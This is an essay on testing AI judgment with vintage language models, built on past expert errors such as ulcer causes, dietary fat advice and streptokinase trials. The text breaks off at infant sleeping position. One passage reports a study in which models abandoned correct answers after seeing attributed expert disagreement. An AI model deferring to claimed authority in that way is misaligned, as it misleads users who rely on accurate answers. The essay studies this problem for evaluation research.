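# Testing AI Judgment on Past Expert Errors, Using Models That Do Not Know the Outcome

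## What is being tested, and why use past expert errors?

Testing AI judgment on past expert errors is a proposed way to find out how far to trust an AI system that disagrees with experts. A tester picks a view that most experts once held but later gave up, then asks a language model trained only on text from before the change how likely the view is to be wrong. The usual example is the stomach ulcer. Most doctors in the mid-twentieth century blamed ulcers on stress and acid, but doctors now mostly trace them to a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, or to common painkillers. A tester could ask a model trained on text from no later than 1980 about the older view and grade its answer against current medical knowledge.

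For this test, a consensus reversal is a case in which most relevant experts endorsed a view or practice and most of them later rejected it because of evidence. The definition requires evidence, since fields also drop ideas because funding runs out or a generation of experts retires, and such changes are a poor guide to who was right.

### When a model and the experts disagree

Suppose a model's analysis implies that a standard treatment does not work, but the specialists who wrote the guideline insist that it does. Health ministry officials lack the expertise to settle the disagreement themselves, so they rely on specialists. But if they ask these specialists to grade the model's reasoning, the specialists will be judging a dispute in which they are involved.

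Mathematics avoids this problem because anyone with the training can check an argument line by line, whoever or whatever produced it. This applies to the refutation that 张 (2026) reported in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, for China's *Science and Technology Daily*. In May 2026 an AI system refuted a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. Checking a claim about the cause of a disease, by contrast, requires trials that may take years.

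In *Vintage Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Owain Evans names three sources of "gold standard" answers for training and grading an AI system: people who rate its output, algorithms that compute whether the output is correct (as a program can tell who has won a game of Go), and the historical record. A test based on past expert errors has to rely on the historical record, because human raters are little help when the best-qualified raters are the ones in dispute, and no algorithm computes what causes ulcers.

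Watching whether a model defers to experts cannot replace testing it on past expert errors. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, published in November 2026, reports an experiment in which models answered questions in medicine, science and law, then answered again after seeing a disagreement attributed to experts. Across five models, accuracy fell from 87.3 to 79.3 percent in medicine and from 85.9 to 77.0 percent in law, with a smaller fall in science. On questions the researchers had classed as high-confidence, the models changed 1,267 answers, and 904 of those changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Four further models, tested on a smaller set of questions, also lost accuracy in all three fields, though in medicine only from 90.4 to 87.3 percent. So a model that agrees with experts may simply be deferring to them, and deference can make it less accurate. However, the "experts" in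 this experiment were only a label in the prompt, and the researchers could count the errors only because they already had the right answers. Past reversals of expert opinion would allow the same kind of count on questions where real experts were wrong.

### Why an ordinary model only recalls the answer

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, gets nearly all its knowledge from text. During training, a program feeds the model a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to give the actual next one a higher probability, and repeats this process trillions of times. Text from 1950 and text from 2020 shape the same parameters, so the finished model has no separate documents that someone could sort by year.

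A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which nothing written is supposed to be in its training data. This date is often vague. For example, *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), a study of how outdated documents affect models' answers, gives a reported cutoff of December 2023 for Meta's Llama 3.1 but no exact cutoff for two other models, Qwen2.5 and MedGemma.

Any model with a training cutoff in the 2020s has processed many pages about *Helicobacter pylori*. If asked what causes ulcers, it will give the modern answer, but it could do so from memory, without any judgment. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) describes a model's forecasting ability as "non-identified" once the model has seen the outcomes. Skill and recall produce the same correct answers, so no number of correct answers about those events can show which one the model used. The paper is about economic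 forecasting, but the same reasoning applies in other fields. When knowledge of later events makes a model's foresight look better than it is, the effect is called lookahead bias.

A little notation makes the gap plain. Write *E*(*t*) for the evidence available at a past date *t*, and *E*(now) for the evidence available today. The tester wants

P(consensus is wrong | *E*(*t*)),

the probability that the consensus is wrong given only what people could have read at the time. An ordinary model returns something closer to

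P(consensus is wrong | *E*(now)),

which for the old theory of ulcers is near 1 however well or badly the model reasons.

Telling a model to pretend that the year is 1980 does not make its knowledge match what experts knew then. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were only 25 to 54 percent as accurate on questions about superseded medical guidelines as on questions about the current versions. A model that often cannot say what doctors used to recommend cannot be relied on to reason from the evidence they had. Models also confuse figures from different dates. Government agencies publish a first estimate of many economic statistics and revise it later, and Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, found that language models mix the first figures with the revisions. A model asked what was known on a given day may therefore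 give a number that nobody had at the time.

The test needs a model that has not learned the outcome. The cleanest candidate is a vintage model, a language model trained from scratch only on text from before a chosen date. Giving old papers to an ordinary model is not enough. *Stale-Document Poisoning* reports that outdated documents can override a correct answer the model has already learned. If a modern model reads the ulcer literature of 1980 and endorses the stress theory, it may therefore be following the papers, and if it rejects the theory, it may be remembering the outcome. The tester learns little about its judgment either way.

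### The steps of the test

The general method is the backtest, a term from finance. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, describes it as running a predictive model as if it were in the past and comparing its predictions with what happened. The method applies to expert consensus as follows.

1. **Choose a consensus and a date.** The date has to fall before the evidence that changed most experts' minds. The tester also has to put the claim in the words of the time. "Could bacteria cause ulcers?" gives the game away, because few people in 1980 had reason to ask. This is hindsight contamination: later knowledge that enters through the people who design the test, in their choice of cases, their wording or their scoring.
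2. **Give the model only earlier knowledge.** The limit applies to its training text, to any later fine-tuning and to any documents it can look up. Later knowledge that gets in by one of these routes is leakage. For its own forecasting questions FutureSearch saves 10,000 to 20,000 web addresses each, at the time of prediction, so that a later backtest can search the web as it stood. Nobody took such a snapshot of medicine in 1980, although dated journals do part of the job.
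3. **Ask for a probability that the consensus is wrong.** A number is better than a yes or no because experts can be right in the main and still far too sure. If the answer amounts to a statement that the consensus is probably wrong, or weaker than the experts say, the model has raised a flag.
4. **Compare the answer with the outcome.** A high probability on a consensus that later fell counts in the model's favour.
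5. **Repeat on consensuses that held.** These are the control cases: views that met a serious challenge and survived it, as the view that HIV causes AIDS did. Without them a model that doubted everything would get a perfect score.

A model might catch an error even if the experts of the day were careful. Evans points out that a language model combines knowledge that no individual has, and that a vintage model could draw on texts from different civilisations that no scholar or library of the period had brought together. For example, a model might find the decisive clue about ulcers in another field's journals, where no ulcer specialist would have looked.

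### Evans's and Finnveden's proposals

The phrase "vintage language model" comes from Evans. His talk is undated, but he treats 2024 as the present. He proposed training a model on text up to 2019 and checking its forecasts against the next five years, which include the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, when human forecasters were often wrong. He also proposed trying to get a model with a 1989 cutoff to reinvent ideas from the following decades, including the web, quantum computing and behavioural economics. His examples don't include an audit of what experts believed, but such an audit fits his broader aim of using AI to make beliefs more accurate.

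Evans notes in the talk that a language model's basic training teaches it to imitate text and does not reward it for saying what is true. A model trained on the medical writing of 1980 will by default write like a doctor of 1980 and repeat the consensus. If it failed to flag the error about ulcers in such an audit, that would be weak evidence that the error was undetectable at the time, because it might only mean that nobody had got the model to do more than imitate.

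In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 23 August 2024), Lukas Finnveden worried that AI systems would lack feedback on long-range forecasts. An AI system can learn to predict tomorrow's newspaper from a plentiful supply of newspapers. For events one to twelve months away, he expected developers to have enough results to find out which styles of reasoning do better. Beyond about a year, he saw no ground truth to train on, so developers would have to rely on human opinion about which forecasts sound sensible. He suggested that a competent model that had seen no data from the last 3, 30 or perhaps 300 years would help, because researchers could use it as a "lab" for testing which types of reasoning do well over long periods.

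Disputes over an expert consensus have the same problem with feedback, often to a worse degree, since mistaken dietary advice can stand for decades. Finnveden also shifted the focus from the model to the method. He wanted lessons that people can read and apply elsewhere, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to work, rather than a 100,000-word prompt that gives good results for reasons nobody understands. A way of weighing evidence that exposed the errors of 1980 might be worth giving to a current model, even though no one would consult a model with a 1980 cutoff about medicine today. That method's record could also be the starting point of a case for trusting the current model. Finnveden credits many of the post's ideas to Carl Shulman, a researcher who has argued for validating AI advice along these lines.

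### Inventing, forecasting and judging

Much of the public interest in vintage models concerns a harder task. At the Indian Institute of Science on 17 February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a test for general intelligence, by which he means all the cognitive capabilities of humans (IISc's *Fireside Chat*, 2026). The test would train a system with a knowledge cutoff of 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis thought the systems of the day could not do this, but expected one to succeed in a few years.

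That is a test of invention. In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026) argues that such invention requires abduction, the forming of a new explanatory hypothesis, and that current language models are structurally incapable of it. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, and induction infers a rule from many cases and their results. On Zahavy's account, Einstein had too few observations for induction, and he could not deduce his axioms because deduction starts from axioms. The early attempts are compatible with this argument. Machina Mirabilis, a model trained on text from before 1900, responded to a description of the photoelectric effect by suggesting that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the quantum, but 张 reports that the model failed most of the time.

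Judging a consensus requires less than coming up with a new theory. A model with a 1980 cutoff could pass the ulcer test without thinking of a bacterium, just by noticing that the studies behind the stress theory supported it less firmly than the textbooks did. A model could therefore fail to come up with general relativity and still pass this kind of test. It could also succeed at general relativity and fail here, since a system can produce many hypotheses without being able to tell which ones are true.

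The two abilities may still have a common source. In *The Einstein AI model*, Thomas Wolf complains that AI developers are building "very obedient students" and says that a scientific breakthrough needs a system able to write "What if everyone is wrong about this?" when the textbooks and experts all agree. A model addresses that question when it flags a consensus. But one of Wolf's own examples suggests that the abilities are separate. Biologists were right that CRISPR is part of a bacterial immune system. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier saw that it could also edit genes, an invention that didn't require overturning a consensus. On the other hand, scientists seldom abandon a theory until they have a rival to replace it, so where no rival existed yet, a model might have to invent a little to judge well.

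Forecasting events is also a different task. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) treated it as separate from invention in *Introducing talkie*, which presented a vintage model with a cutoff at the end of 1930. They measured how surprising the model found short descriptions of later historical events, and proposed testing invention against later patents and papers. A forecast of an event can be checked on a set date, but there is no set date by which experts will admit that a consensus is wrong. For example, a shrewd model in 1980 might, without contradiction, have given a 60 percent chance that the stress theory was mistaken and a 10 percent chance that doctors would drop it within ten years. The tester wants the first number but can check it only against the later verdict of experts. If a consensus is false but still accepted, it will be counted among the control cases, and a model that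 correctly doubts it will be marked down for a false alarm.

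## What did the evidence show before the ulcer and dietary fat advice changed?

Whether a model should have flagged the ulcer error depends on its cutoff, because the decisive observations came between 1979 and 1993. A reader in 1975 had grounds to call the acid theory incomplete but little reason to blame a bacterium. By 1990, trials had provided strong evidence that a bacterium was responsible.

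The error also has to be worded carefully, because specialists considered more causes than stress and acid, and their views changed over the decades. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) describes a literature of the 1940s and 1950s in which acid was weighed against personality, anxiety, heredity and the stomach's own defences. In 1950, two doctors, Sullivan and McKell, expressed the theory as the sum of the contributing factors divided by the patient's resistance to ulcers, and they did not list bacteria among the factors. By the early 1980s, according to the philosopher Paul Thagard's *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (1997), most specialists saw excess acid, rather than stress, as the main cause, and stress as one possible reason for the excess.

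The experts were right that acid matters, but they missed the infection that causes most ulcers. In a Dutch trial that Thagard cites, antibiotics and bismuth cured 83 percent of patients, and adding an acid-suppressing drug raised the figure to 98 percent. So a tester should ask separately whether the acid theory leaves out a major cause and whether that cause is a bacterium.

### Ulcers with a 1975 cutoff

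Pathologists had seen spiral bacteria in human stomachs long before anyone connected them with ulcers. Warren and Marshall reviewed these sightings in a pair of letters to *The Lancet*, *Unidentified curved bacilli on gastric epithelium in active chronic gastritis* (1983). In 1938 Doenges found the bacteria in 43 percent of 242 stomachs at autopsy, but most of the tissue had decayed too far for him to tell whether it was diseased. In 1940 Freedberg and Barron found them in 37 percent of 35 stomachs that surgeons had partly removed, and concluded that harmless bacteria had settled near existing ulcers and tumours.

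In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a leading American gastroenterologist, examined stomach biopsies from more than 1,100 people and reported no such bacteria. His method could not support that conclusion, because he used a routine stain, which shows these bacteria poorly, instead of a silver stain. Freedberg and Barron had stressed the need for silver 14 years earlier, in a paper that Palmer cited. The large sample did not help, because every specimen had the same problem. A careful reader of both papers in 1954 could have seen this and given Palmer's result little weight.

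Radomski and colleagues doubt the usual account that Palmer's study ended the bacterial theory. They searched PubMed for English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before his study, and could analyse 162. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 contained the letters "acid". The search missed papers in other languages or outside PubMed, but I doubt that including them would reverse such a large imbalance. The imbalance also fits other developments in those years. Other laboratories had failed to reproduce early claims that particular bacteria caused ulcers, and surgeons were getting good results by cutting the vagus nerve, which drives acid secretion.

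A tester who builds a backtest question around Palmer relies on a story that later researchers told, which is a form of hindsight contamination. The literature of the time also contained hardly any arguments that bacteria caused ulcers, so a model trained on it could not simply repeat a dissenting camp's view.

In 1975 Steer and Colin-Jones saw bacteria in 80 percent of patients with stomach ulcers. They identified the bacteria as *Pseudomonas*, possibly a contaminant, and the finding attracted little interest. By then there were several published reports of bacteria in the stomach, one large but flawed study that had found none, and no evidence that the bacteria did any harm. A careful reader should have doubted the textbook claim that the stomach is sterile, and put the chance that bacteria cause most ulcers low but well above zero.

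Some relevant experience never reached the medical literature. According to Science-Based Medicine, a website that assesses medical claims, the Greek general practitioner John Lykoudis began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958 and eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 patients. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his manuscript in 1966, and no copy survives for a vintage model to learn from. Even a reader who had the manuscript might have been right to hesitate, since Lykoudis never identified a bacterium and his surviving notes do not record how each patient fared.

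### Ulcers with a 1984 cutoff

Two developments then produced evidence that nobody could have found by reading existing work. The first was the flexible endoscope, which gave pathologists fresh, well-preserved stomach tissue in the 1970s. In June 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, noticed bacteria on a badly inflamed sample. In *The Discovery and Pathology of H pylori*, Warren (1999) recalls that his colleagues did not believe him until a silver stain showed vast numbers of bacteria. Most then suggested that the inflammation had come before the bacteria. He re-examined 20 old samples from the lower part of the stomach that were on file as normal, and found bacteria in just one. That sample turned out to be inflamed, and the pathologist who had filed it agreed that he had miscoded it.

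The second development was a way to grow the bacteria. Warren and Barry Marshall, a trainee physician, failed to grow them from their first 34 samples, partly because laboratory staff threw the plates away after two days. Over the Easter weekend of 1982, the staff left a plate in the incubator for longer, and colonies appeared. Marshall, Royce and colleagues report in *Original isolation of Campylobacter pyloridis from human gastric mucosa* that they grew the organism from eleven biopsies that April and May. Most cultures took at least three days to become visible.

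The main results came out in June 1984, in Marshall and Warren's *Unidentified curved bacilli in the stomach of patients with gastritis and peptic ulceration*. They had studied 100 patients referred for endoscopy, 58 of whom carried the bacteria. All 13 patients with ulcers of the duodenum, the first part of the intestine, carried them, as did 18 of the 22 with stomach ulcers. Four patients had both kinds, so 27 of the 31 ulcer patients carried the bacteria. But nearly half of the patients without an ulcer carried them too, so the bacteria were not enough to cause an ulcer by themselves.

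Bacteria might have moved into tissue that was already damaged, as Freedberg and Barron had thought, rather than causing the damage. Marshall and Warren therefore took their samples from intact tissue away from any ulcer, and checked that the link between bacteria and inflammation held in patients who had no ulcer. They found bacteria in 38 of 40 samples with active inflammation and only 2 of 31 with none, which made it unlikely that the bacteria were harmless residents. They also noted that ulcers came back after acid-suppressing drugs had healed them, but that relapse seemed less common after treatment with a bismuth compound, which kills the bacteria. Still, they conceded that "cause-and-effect cannot be proved in a study of this kind".

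Specialists were unimpressed. The organisers of an Australian gastroenterology meeting accepted 59 of 67 submissions for 1983 but rejected Marshall's. *The Lancet* delayed the 1984 paper for months because, according to Warren, the editor could not find reviewers who believed it. The journal published it two weeks after a British laboratory submitted similar results.

Thagard argues that this doubt was partly reasonable. He treats a scientist's beliefs as a network. If one claim explains another, the scientist tends to accept both or reject both. If two claims contradict each other or compete to explain the same fact, accepting one counts against the other. Observations get some priority, though a scientist can still reject them as mistakes. The most coherent set of beliefs satisfies as many of these constraints as possible, giving more weight to the stronger ones.

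In 1983, the bacterial theory fitted badly with what a typical specialist believed. The competing acid theory explained why acid-suppressing drugs worked, and Science-Based Medicine puts healing on those drugs at over 90 percent, against about 30 percent on placebo. Specialists also thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in, and contamination could easily explain Warren's samples. When Thagard ran the network on a computer, the program rejected the bacterial theory with the beliefs of 1983 and accepted it with those of 1995. Marshall and Warren started from different beliefs because they had seen the bacteria repeatedly and knew that contamination was not a plausible explanation.

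This is a good defence of specialists who did not accept the new theory in 1983, but a weaker defence of their confidence in the old one. Thagard himself points out that nobody knew why some people produced too much acid, and that ulcers were known to recur when patients stopped the drugs. His method also sorts claims only into accepted and rejected, because he saw no way to give them probabilities that weren't arbitrary. A backtest requires such a probability, and a reader can think a theory more likely false than true and still think it well worth a trial.

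So a model with a cutoff at the end of 1984 should have flagged the acid theory as incomplete and named the bacterium as a serious candidate. Stating that bacteria cause most ulcers would have been correct but overconfident. With a cutoff at the end of 1983, its training data could have included the two letters but not the ulcer figures, so a much weaker warning would have been fair.

### Ulcers with a 1990 cutoff

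The best-known experiment in this history showed less about ulcers than people often suppose. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria. *Attempt to fulfil Koch's postulates for pyloric Campylobacter* (Marshall, Armstrong and colleagues, 1985) reports that he had a mild illness, with gastritis, or inflammation of the stomach, on the tenth day that had largely cleared by the fourteenth. Koch's postulates are a traditional set of conditions for proving that a microbe causes a disease, and the last requires the microbe to produce the disease in a new host. The experiment met that condition for gastritis but not for ulcers, because Marshall never developed one.

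Stronger evidence came from killing the bacteria in people who already had ulcers. Marshall, Warren and their colleagues randomly assigned 100 infected patients with duodenal ulcers to take either an acid-suppressing drug or bismuth, plus either an antibiotic or a placebo. Thagard reports from their 1988 results that ulcers healed in 92 percent of patients whose bacteria were gone by the tenth week and in 61 percent of the others. Within a year, ulcers had returned in 21 percent of the patients free of infection and 84 percent of those still infected. Groups in Ireland and the Netherlands published similar findings in 1987 and 1990.

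A model with a 1990 cutoff should therefore have given the bacterial theory a high probability, at least for duodenal ulcers. Some doubt remained because the main comparison, between patients who lost the infection and patients who kept it, was not randomized. Critics also argued that bismuth might heal ulcers in some other way, and that patients could guess their treatment because bismuth darkens the stools. In 1993, an Austrian team addressed the objections about bismuth by treating patients without it. Thagard gives their recurrence rates as 85 percent without antibiotics and 2 percent with them.

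In February 1994 an expert panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for every infected ulcer patient. Its statement, *Helicobacter pylori in Peptic Ulcer Disease* (1994), still called a causal link with ulcers harder to establish than the link with gastritis, because researchers had no animal model and most infected people never get an ulcer. Marshall (2014) recalls in *Helicobacter pylori* that journals would not print the word "cure" until about five years after his self-experiment, and that leading American journals took almost ten years to treat the theory as proven. A model that flagged the acid theory as doubtful in 1990 would have been only a few years ahead of much of the profession, and it could have based that judgment on the trials.

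### Dietary fat with a 1977 cutoff

Unlike in the ulcer case, the weakness in the evidence for the dietary fat advice was visible from the start. In 1977 a US Senate committee under George McGovern published *Dietary Goals for the United States*, which advised Americans to cut total fat from about 40 to 30 percent of their calories, saturated fat (plentiful in butter and fatty meat) to 10 percent, and dietary cholesterol to 300 milligrams a day. The evidence was better for some of these goals than for others, though public debate tends to treat them as one.

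The scientific case rested on cholesterol in the blood. Ancel Keys and his colleagues had fed volunteers controlled diets and by 1965 had fitted a formula to the results:

Δ*C* = 1.35 × (2Δ*S* − Δ*P*) + 1.5Δ*Z*

Here Δ means a change, *C* is blood cholesterol in milligrams per decilitre, *S* and *P* are the percentages of calories from saturated and polyunsaturated fat, and *Z* is the square root of the milligrams of cholesterol eaten per 1,000 calories. The equation has no term for total fat. The Senate committee put the American diet at 16 percent saturated and 7 percent polyunsaturated fat, and wanted 10 percent of each. For that change, the equation gives 1.35 × (−12 − 3), a fall of about 20 milligrams per decilitre, or roughly a tenth of a typical American's level at the time. Long-running studies, such as one in Framingham, Massachusetts, had also shown that people with higher blood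 cholesterol had more heart disease.

The committee lacked good evidence from trials that people who changed their diet lived longer. Zoë Harcombe and colleagues (2015) checked this in *Evidence from randomised controlled trials did not support the introduction of dietary fat guidelines in 1977 and 1983*; similar British advice was issued in 1983. They pooled the six trials available by 1983, which included 2,467 men and no women. In the groups that changed their diet, 370 men died, 207 of them from heart disease. In the control groups, 370 men also died, 216 of them from heart disease. The risk ratio for death from heart disease was 0.989, where 1 means no difference, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.784 to 1.247. Blood cholesterol fell further in the men who changed their diet, but there was no corresponding reduction in deaths.

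The review only roughly tested the evidence of 1977. One of its six trials, from Sydney, was published in 1978. The review left out another trial, of more than 9,000 people in Minnesota, because its full results were unpublished in 1977. Ivan Frantz and colleagues finished that trial in 1973 but did not publish the full results, which showed no benefit, until 1989. A model with a 1977 cutoff would not have been trained on either trial's results.

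Critics objected to the conclusion more than to the calculations. In an editorial in the same journal, Rahul Bahl argued that trials were not the only relevant evidence and that population studies had linked saturated fat to heart disease. Most of the men in the trials already had heart disease, so the results may not apply to healthy people. The trials also tested different diets. Several replaced animal fat with vegetable oil, and only one, with fewer than 300 men, tested a large cut in total fat. Harcombe and colleagues counted only deaths, which left out heart attacks that men survived, even though trials in Oslo and Los Angeles had reported fewer heart problems on the changed diets.

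The confidence interval supports the critics' point that the trials were too small to settle whether the diets prevented heart deaths. It includes both a 20 percent fall in heart deaths and a 20 percent rise. If the diets had cut heart deaths by 17 percent, trials of this combined size would have failed to show it clearly about two times in three. Harcombe and colleagues were right that the trials did not support the advice, though the trials did not refute it.

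A careful reader in 1977 could have concluded that saturated fat raised blood cholesterol, that the benefit to health was plausible but unproven, and that the goal for total fat had the least evidence behind it. Some experts did say so. In 1980 the Food and Nutrition Board of the US National Academy of Sciences declined to recommend that healthy people cut their cholesterol intake. This complicates the case as a test of AI judgment, since a model that doubted the 1977 goals would have been agreeing with one side of an existing dispute.

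### Did later evidence reverse the advice on fat?

*Low-Fat Dietary Pattern and Risk of Cardiovascular Disease* (Howard et al., 2006) reported the largest trial of reducing total fat, which followed 48,835 women in the Women's Health Initiative for an average of eight years. The low-fat group reduced the share of their calories from fat by 8.2 percentage points more than the comparison group did, yet their risk of coronary heart disease was almost the same (hazard ratio 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.06). This is strong evidence against a large benefit from general low-fat advice. It is weaker evidence about saturated fat, which fell by only 2.9 points.

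The standard summary of the evidence on saturated fat is *Reduction in saturated fat intake for cardiovascular disease* (Lee Hooper and colleagues, 2020), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical trials. It found that people who cut down on saturated fat for at least two years had 17 percent fewer cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes (confidence interval 2 to 30 percent), but it found little or no effect on deaths. Harcombe and colleagues had pooled several of the same trials, so part of the disagreement is over whether to count events or only deaths. Defenders of the advice add that the benefit was larger where blood cholesterol fell more, as their theory predicts. Sceptics reply that a diet that prevents heart attacks ought eventually to prevent some deaths.

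| | Goal in 1977 | Later trial evidence | What became of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fat | 30 percent of calories | No clear effect on heart disease in the Women's Health Initiative | US guidelines moved to a range of 20 to 35 percent in 2005 |
| Saturated fat | 10 percent of calories | Fewer cardiovascular events, little or no effect on deaths | The 10 percent limit remains |
| Dietary cholesterol | 300 milligrams a day | No large trial of cholesterol alone | US guidelines dropped the numerical limit in their 2015–2020 edition |

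The US guidelines of January 2026 did not settle the argument. They kept the 10 percent limit on saturated fat, but recommended full-fat dairy and listed butter and beef tallow as cooking options, so both critics and defenders of the old advice can cite them. They also called for better research into which fats are healthiest. Guidelines record what a government decided to recommend, which may differ from what most experts believe.

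Low-fat advice comes closest to a consensus reversal as defined here, because a large trial undercut it and most experts no longer promote it. The numerical limit on dietary cholesterol is a weaker example, because officials dropped it without a decisive trial. The advice on saturated fat has not been reversed, and a tester who scored a model's doubts about it as correct would be taking a side in an unresolved dispute.

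The ulcer case has the clearer correct answer, but finding it took fresh tissue, a silver stain and a plate forgotten in an incubator. A tester would therefore learn little about a model's judgment if it missed the answer using only the evidence available in 1975. The dietary fat case tests judgment better, because the gap between the trials and the advice was already visible in 1977, but its correct answer is less clear. A tester could instead ask a narrower question, such as whether a large trial of a low-fat diet would find fewer heart attacks, and grade the reply against the 2006 result.

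## Has re-reading only the evidence of the time exposed expert errors before?

Medical researchers have run backtests of this kind since 1992, using arithmetic instead of a language model. They pooled the studies available at each date and compared the result with what experts were recommending at the time. Harcombe's review of the early diet trials was a late example. In some cases the pooled studies had contradicted the experts for ten years or more. The exact dates are somewhat suspect because the researchers already knew the answer when they pooled the studies.

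### Pooling heart attack trials year by year

The method is cumulative meta-analysis. A meta-analysis combines similar studies into one estimate, giving larger studies more weight. A cumulative one repeats the calculation each time a new study comes out, so the analyst can look for the date at which the answer became clear. In the simplest version, each study has a score *Z*, its estimated effect divided by its standard error, and *t* studies of equal size combine as

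*Z*(*t*) = (*Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₜ) / √*t*

By convention, a score above 1.96 or below −1.96 is statistically significant. Four studies that each score 1 are not significant separately, but their combined score is 4/2 = 2, which is. A group of papers can therefore support a conclusion that is not in any of them.

The best-known case is streptokinase, a drug that dissolves the blood clots behind most heart attacks. In *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction*, Lau, Antman and colleagues (1992) combined the results of 33 trials of the drug from 1959 to 1988. By 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients, the pooled odds of death were 26 percent lower with streptokinase (odds ratio 0.74, 95 percent confidence interval 0.59 to 0.92). The next 25 trials enrolled 34,542 patients and hardly changed the estimate.

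The same group compared pooled trial results with the advice experts gave doctors in review articles and textbook chapters (Antman, Lau and colleagues, 1992, *A comparison of results of meta-analyses of randomized control trials*). They found, as quoted in the James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials*, that trials could have shown that clot-dissolving drugs worked 13 years before more than half the experts recommended them, even for specific uses. For antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin, the delay was ten years. Some experts also kept recommending treatments that had no effect on mortality or were potentially harmful.

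This work is stronger as a backtest because it covers 15 treatments, so its conclusions don't rest on one example, and because its calculation for 1973 left out every later trial. But the researchers knew the later history when they chose the question, the search terms and the outcome (death from any cause). They also used a method that few doctors in 1973 would have recognised, since the word "meta-analysis" dates only from 1976. Their result shows what someone could have worked out in principle, which is more than an ordinary reader of the time could have been expected to see.

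### Was the answer clear by 1973?

If a drug does nothing, a single test at the usual threshold has a 5 percent chance of showing an effect. That chance rises if an analyst repeats the test after every trial and stops at the first significant result. Higgins, Whitehead and Simmonds (2010) simulated this for a treatment with no effect in *Sequential methods for random-effects meta-analysis*. The uncorrected method wrongly found a benefit in 4.8 percent of runs with about five studies, 7.5 percent with about ten and 9.7 percent with about twenty. The intended rate was 2.5 percent, because the simulation counted only errors in the treatment's favour. The error rates were higher still when the true effect varied between studies.

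The number of trials also depends on their results, because researchers tend to follow up promising findings and drop disappointing ones. *Accumulation Bias in Meta-Analysis* (ter Schure and Grünwald, 2019) gives an example in which the treatment does nothing, a significant positive result always leads to another study, and a non-significant one rarely does. Among series that reach five studies, the average pooled score is 2.0, which is above the usual threshold for statistical significance. They chose extreme numbers to illustrate the effect, so real research should be less distorted.

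They recommend likelihood ratios instead. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the data are if the treatment has a specified effect than if it has none. Multiplying the ratios from successive studies gives a running product. If the treatment does nothing, the chance that this product ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks it.

For streptokinase, the date when the evidence became sufficient depends heavily on the standard of proof. *Misleading meta-analysis* (Egger and Davey Smith, 1995) used a much stricter significance threshold, one chance in a thousand, which the trials met in 1977. *Intravenous streptokinase for myocardial infarction* (Boesen and Gluud, 2024) corrected for repeated testing as data accumulated and for differences between the trials. Its threshold starts high and falls as more patients enrol.

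| Standard of proof for streptokinase | When the trials met it |
|---|---|
| Usual threshold, uncorrected | 1973 |
| One chance in a thousand, uncorrected | 1977 |
| Corrected for repeated looks and differences between trials | 1985 |
| Corrected, using only trials against placebo or no treatment | Borderline with a trial published in 1986, clearer with one from 1988 |

Boesen and Gluud go further and doubt that anyone should have pooled these trials. On this view, experts were right to wait. Some trials compared streptokinase with heparin, another drug that acts on clotting, and others with glucose, a placebo or nothing. The largest trials counted deaths over periods from three weeks to six months. Before the very large trials published in 1986 and 1988, only one large trial had been both blinded and placebo-controlled.

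However, *Effect of intravenous streptokinase on acute myocardial infarction* (Stampfer, Goldhaber and colleagues, 1982) pooled the existing trials four years before the first of the very large ones was published. Boesen and Gluud give the 1982 estimate as a 20 percent lower risk of death, and the 1986 trial found 19 percent. Hindsight cannot explain such a close match, though luck may have helped. By 1982 a careful reader had good reason to think that experts were too sceptical of the drug, but the case that a reader could have concluded this in 1973 is much weaker. A vintage model with a 1983 cutoff might not have needed to pool the trials itself, because it could have learned the result from the 1982 paper.

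The same method also produced a false alarm. By 1990, the pooled results of seven small trials seemed to show that magnesium injections prevented deaths after heart attacks (p < 0.001). In 1993, an updated meta-analysis led to calls for doctors to adopt the treatment immediately. A very large trial published in 1995 found no benefit, and a later Cochrane review does not support using it. A model that simply pooled the trials in 1990 would have wrongly reported that experts were neglecting a useful treatment.

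Egger and Davey Smith suspected that researchers had left small negative trials unpublished. Small studies should scatter evenly around the true effect, but the magnesium trials had a gap where unfavourable results should have been. The streptokinase trials had no such gap. Egger and Davey Smith therefore advised distrusting any meta-analysis based only on small trials, however significant its result. The advice is sensible, but they wrote it after the large trial had exposed the problem.

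It is hard to tell whether the streptokinase or the magnesium case is more typical. *Accumulating Research* (Clarke, Brice and Chalmers, 2014) covers 50 reports containing more than 1,500 cumulative meta-analyses. Some early benefits faded as trials accumulated, a smaller number of treatments that first looked ineffective later showed a benefit, and other results were stable throughout. Nearly all of these analyses were retrospective, and researchers may have published the more striking ones, so the collection gives no error rate for the method. Some questions also could not have been answered from the evidence of the time. Sixteen small trials over 23 years did not show whether steroids helped or harmed people with brain injuries, and a very large trial then found that they increased deaths.

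### Infant sleeping position

From the mid-1950s to 1988, many baby-care books recommended putting infants to sleep on their fronts. Benjamin Spock's *Baby and Child Care* recommended back sleeping in its 1955 edition and front sleeping in 1956. Spock later argued that a baby lying on its back was more likely to choke on vomit. Doctors now regard front sleeping as a major cause of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the unexplained death of an apparently healthy baby.

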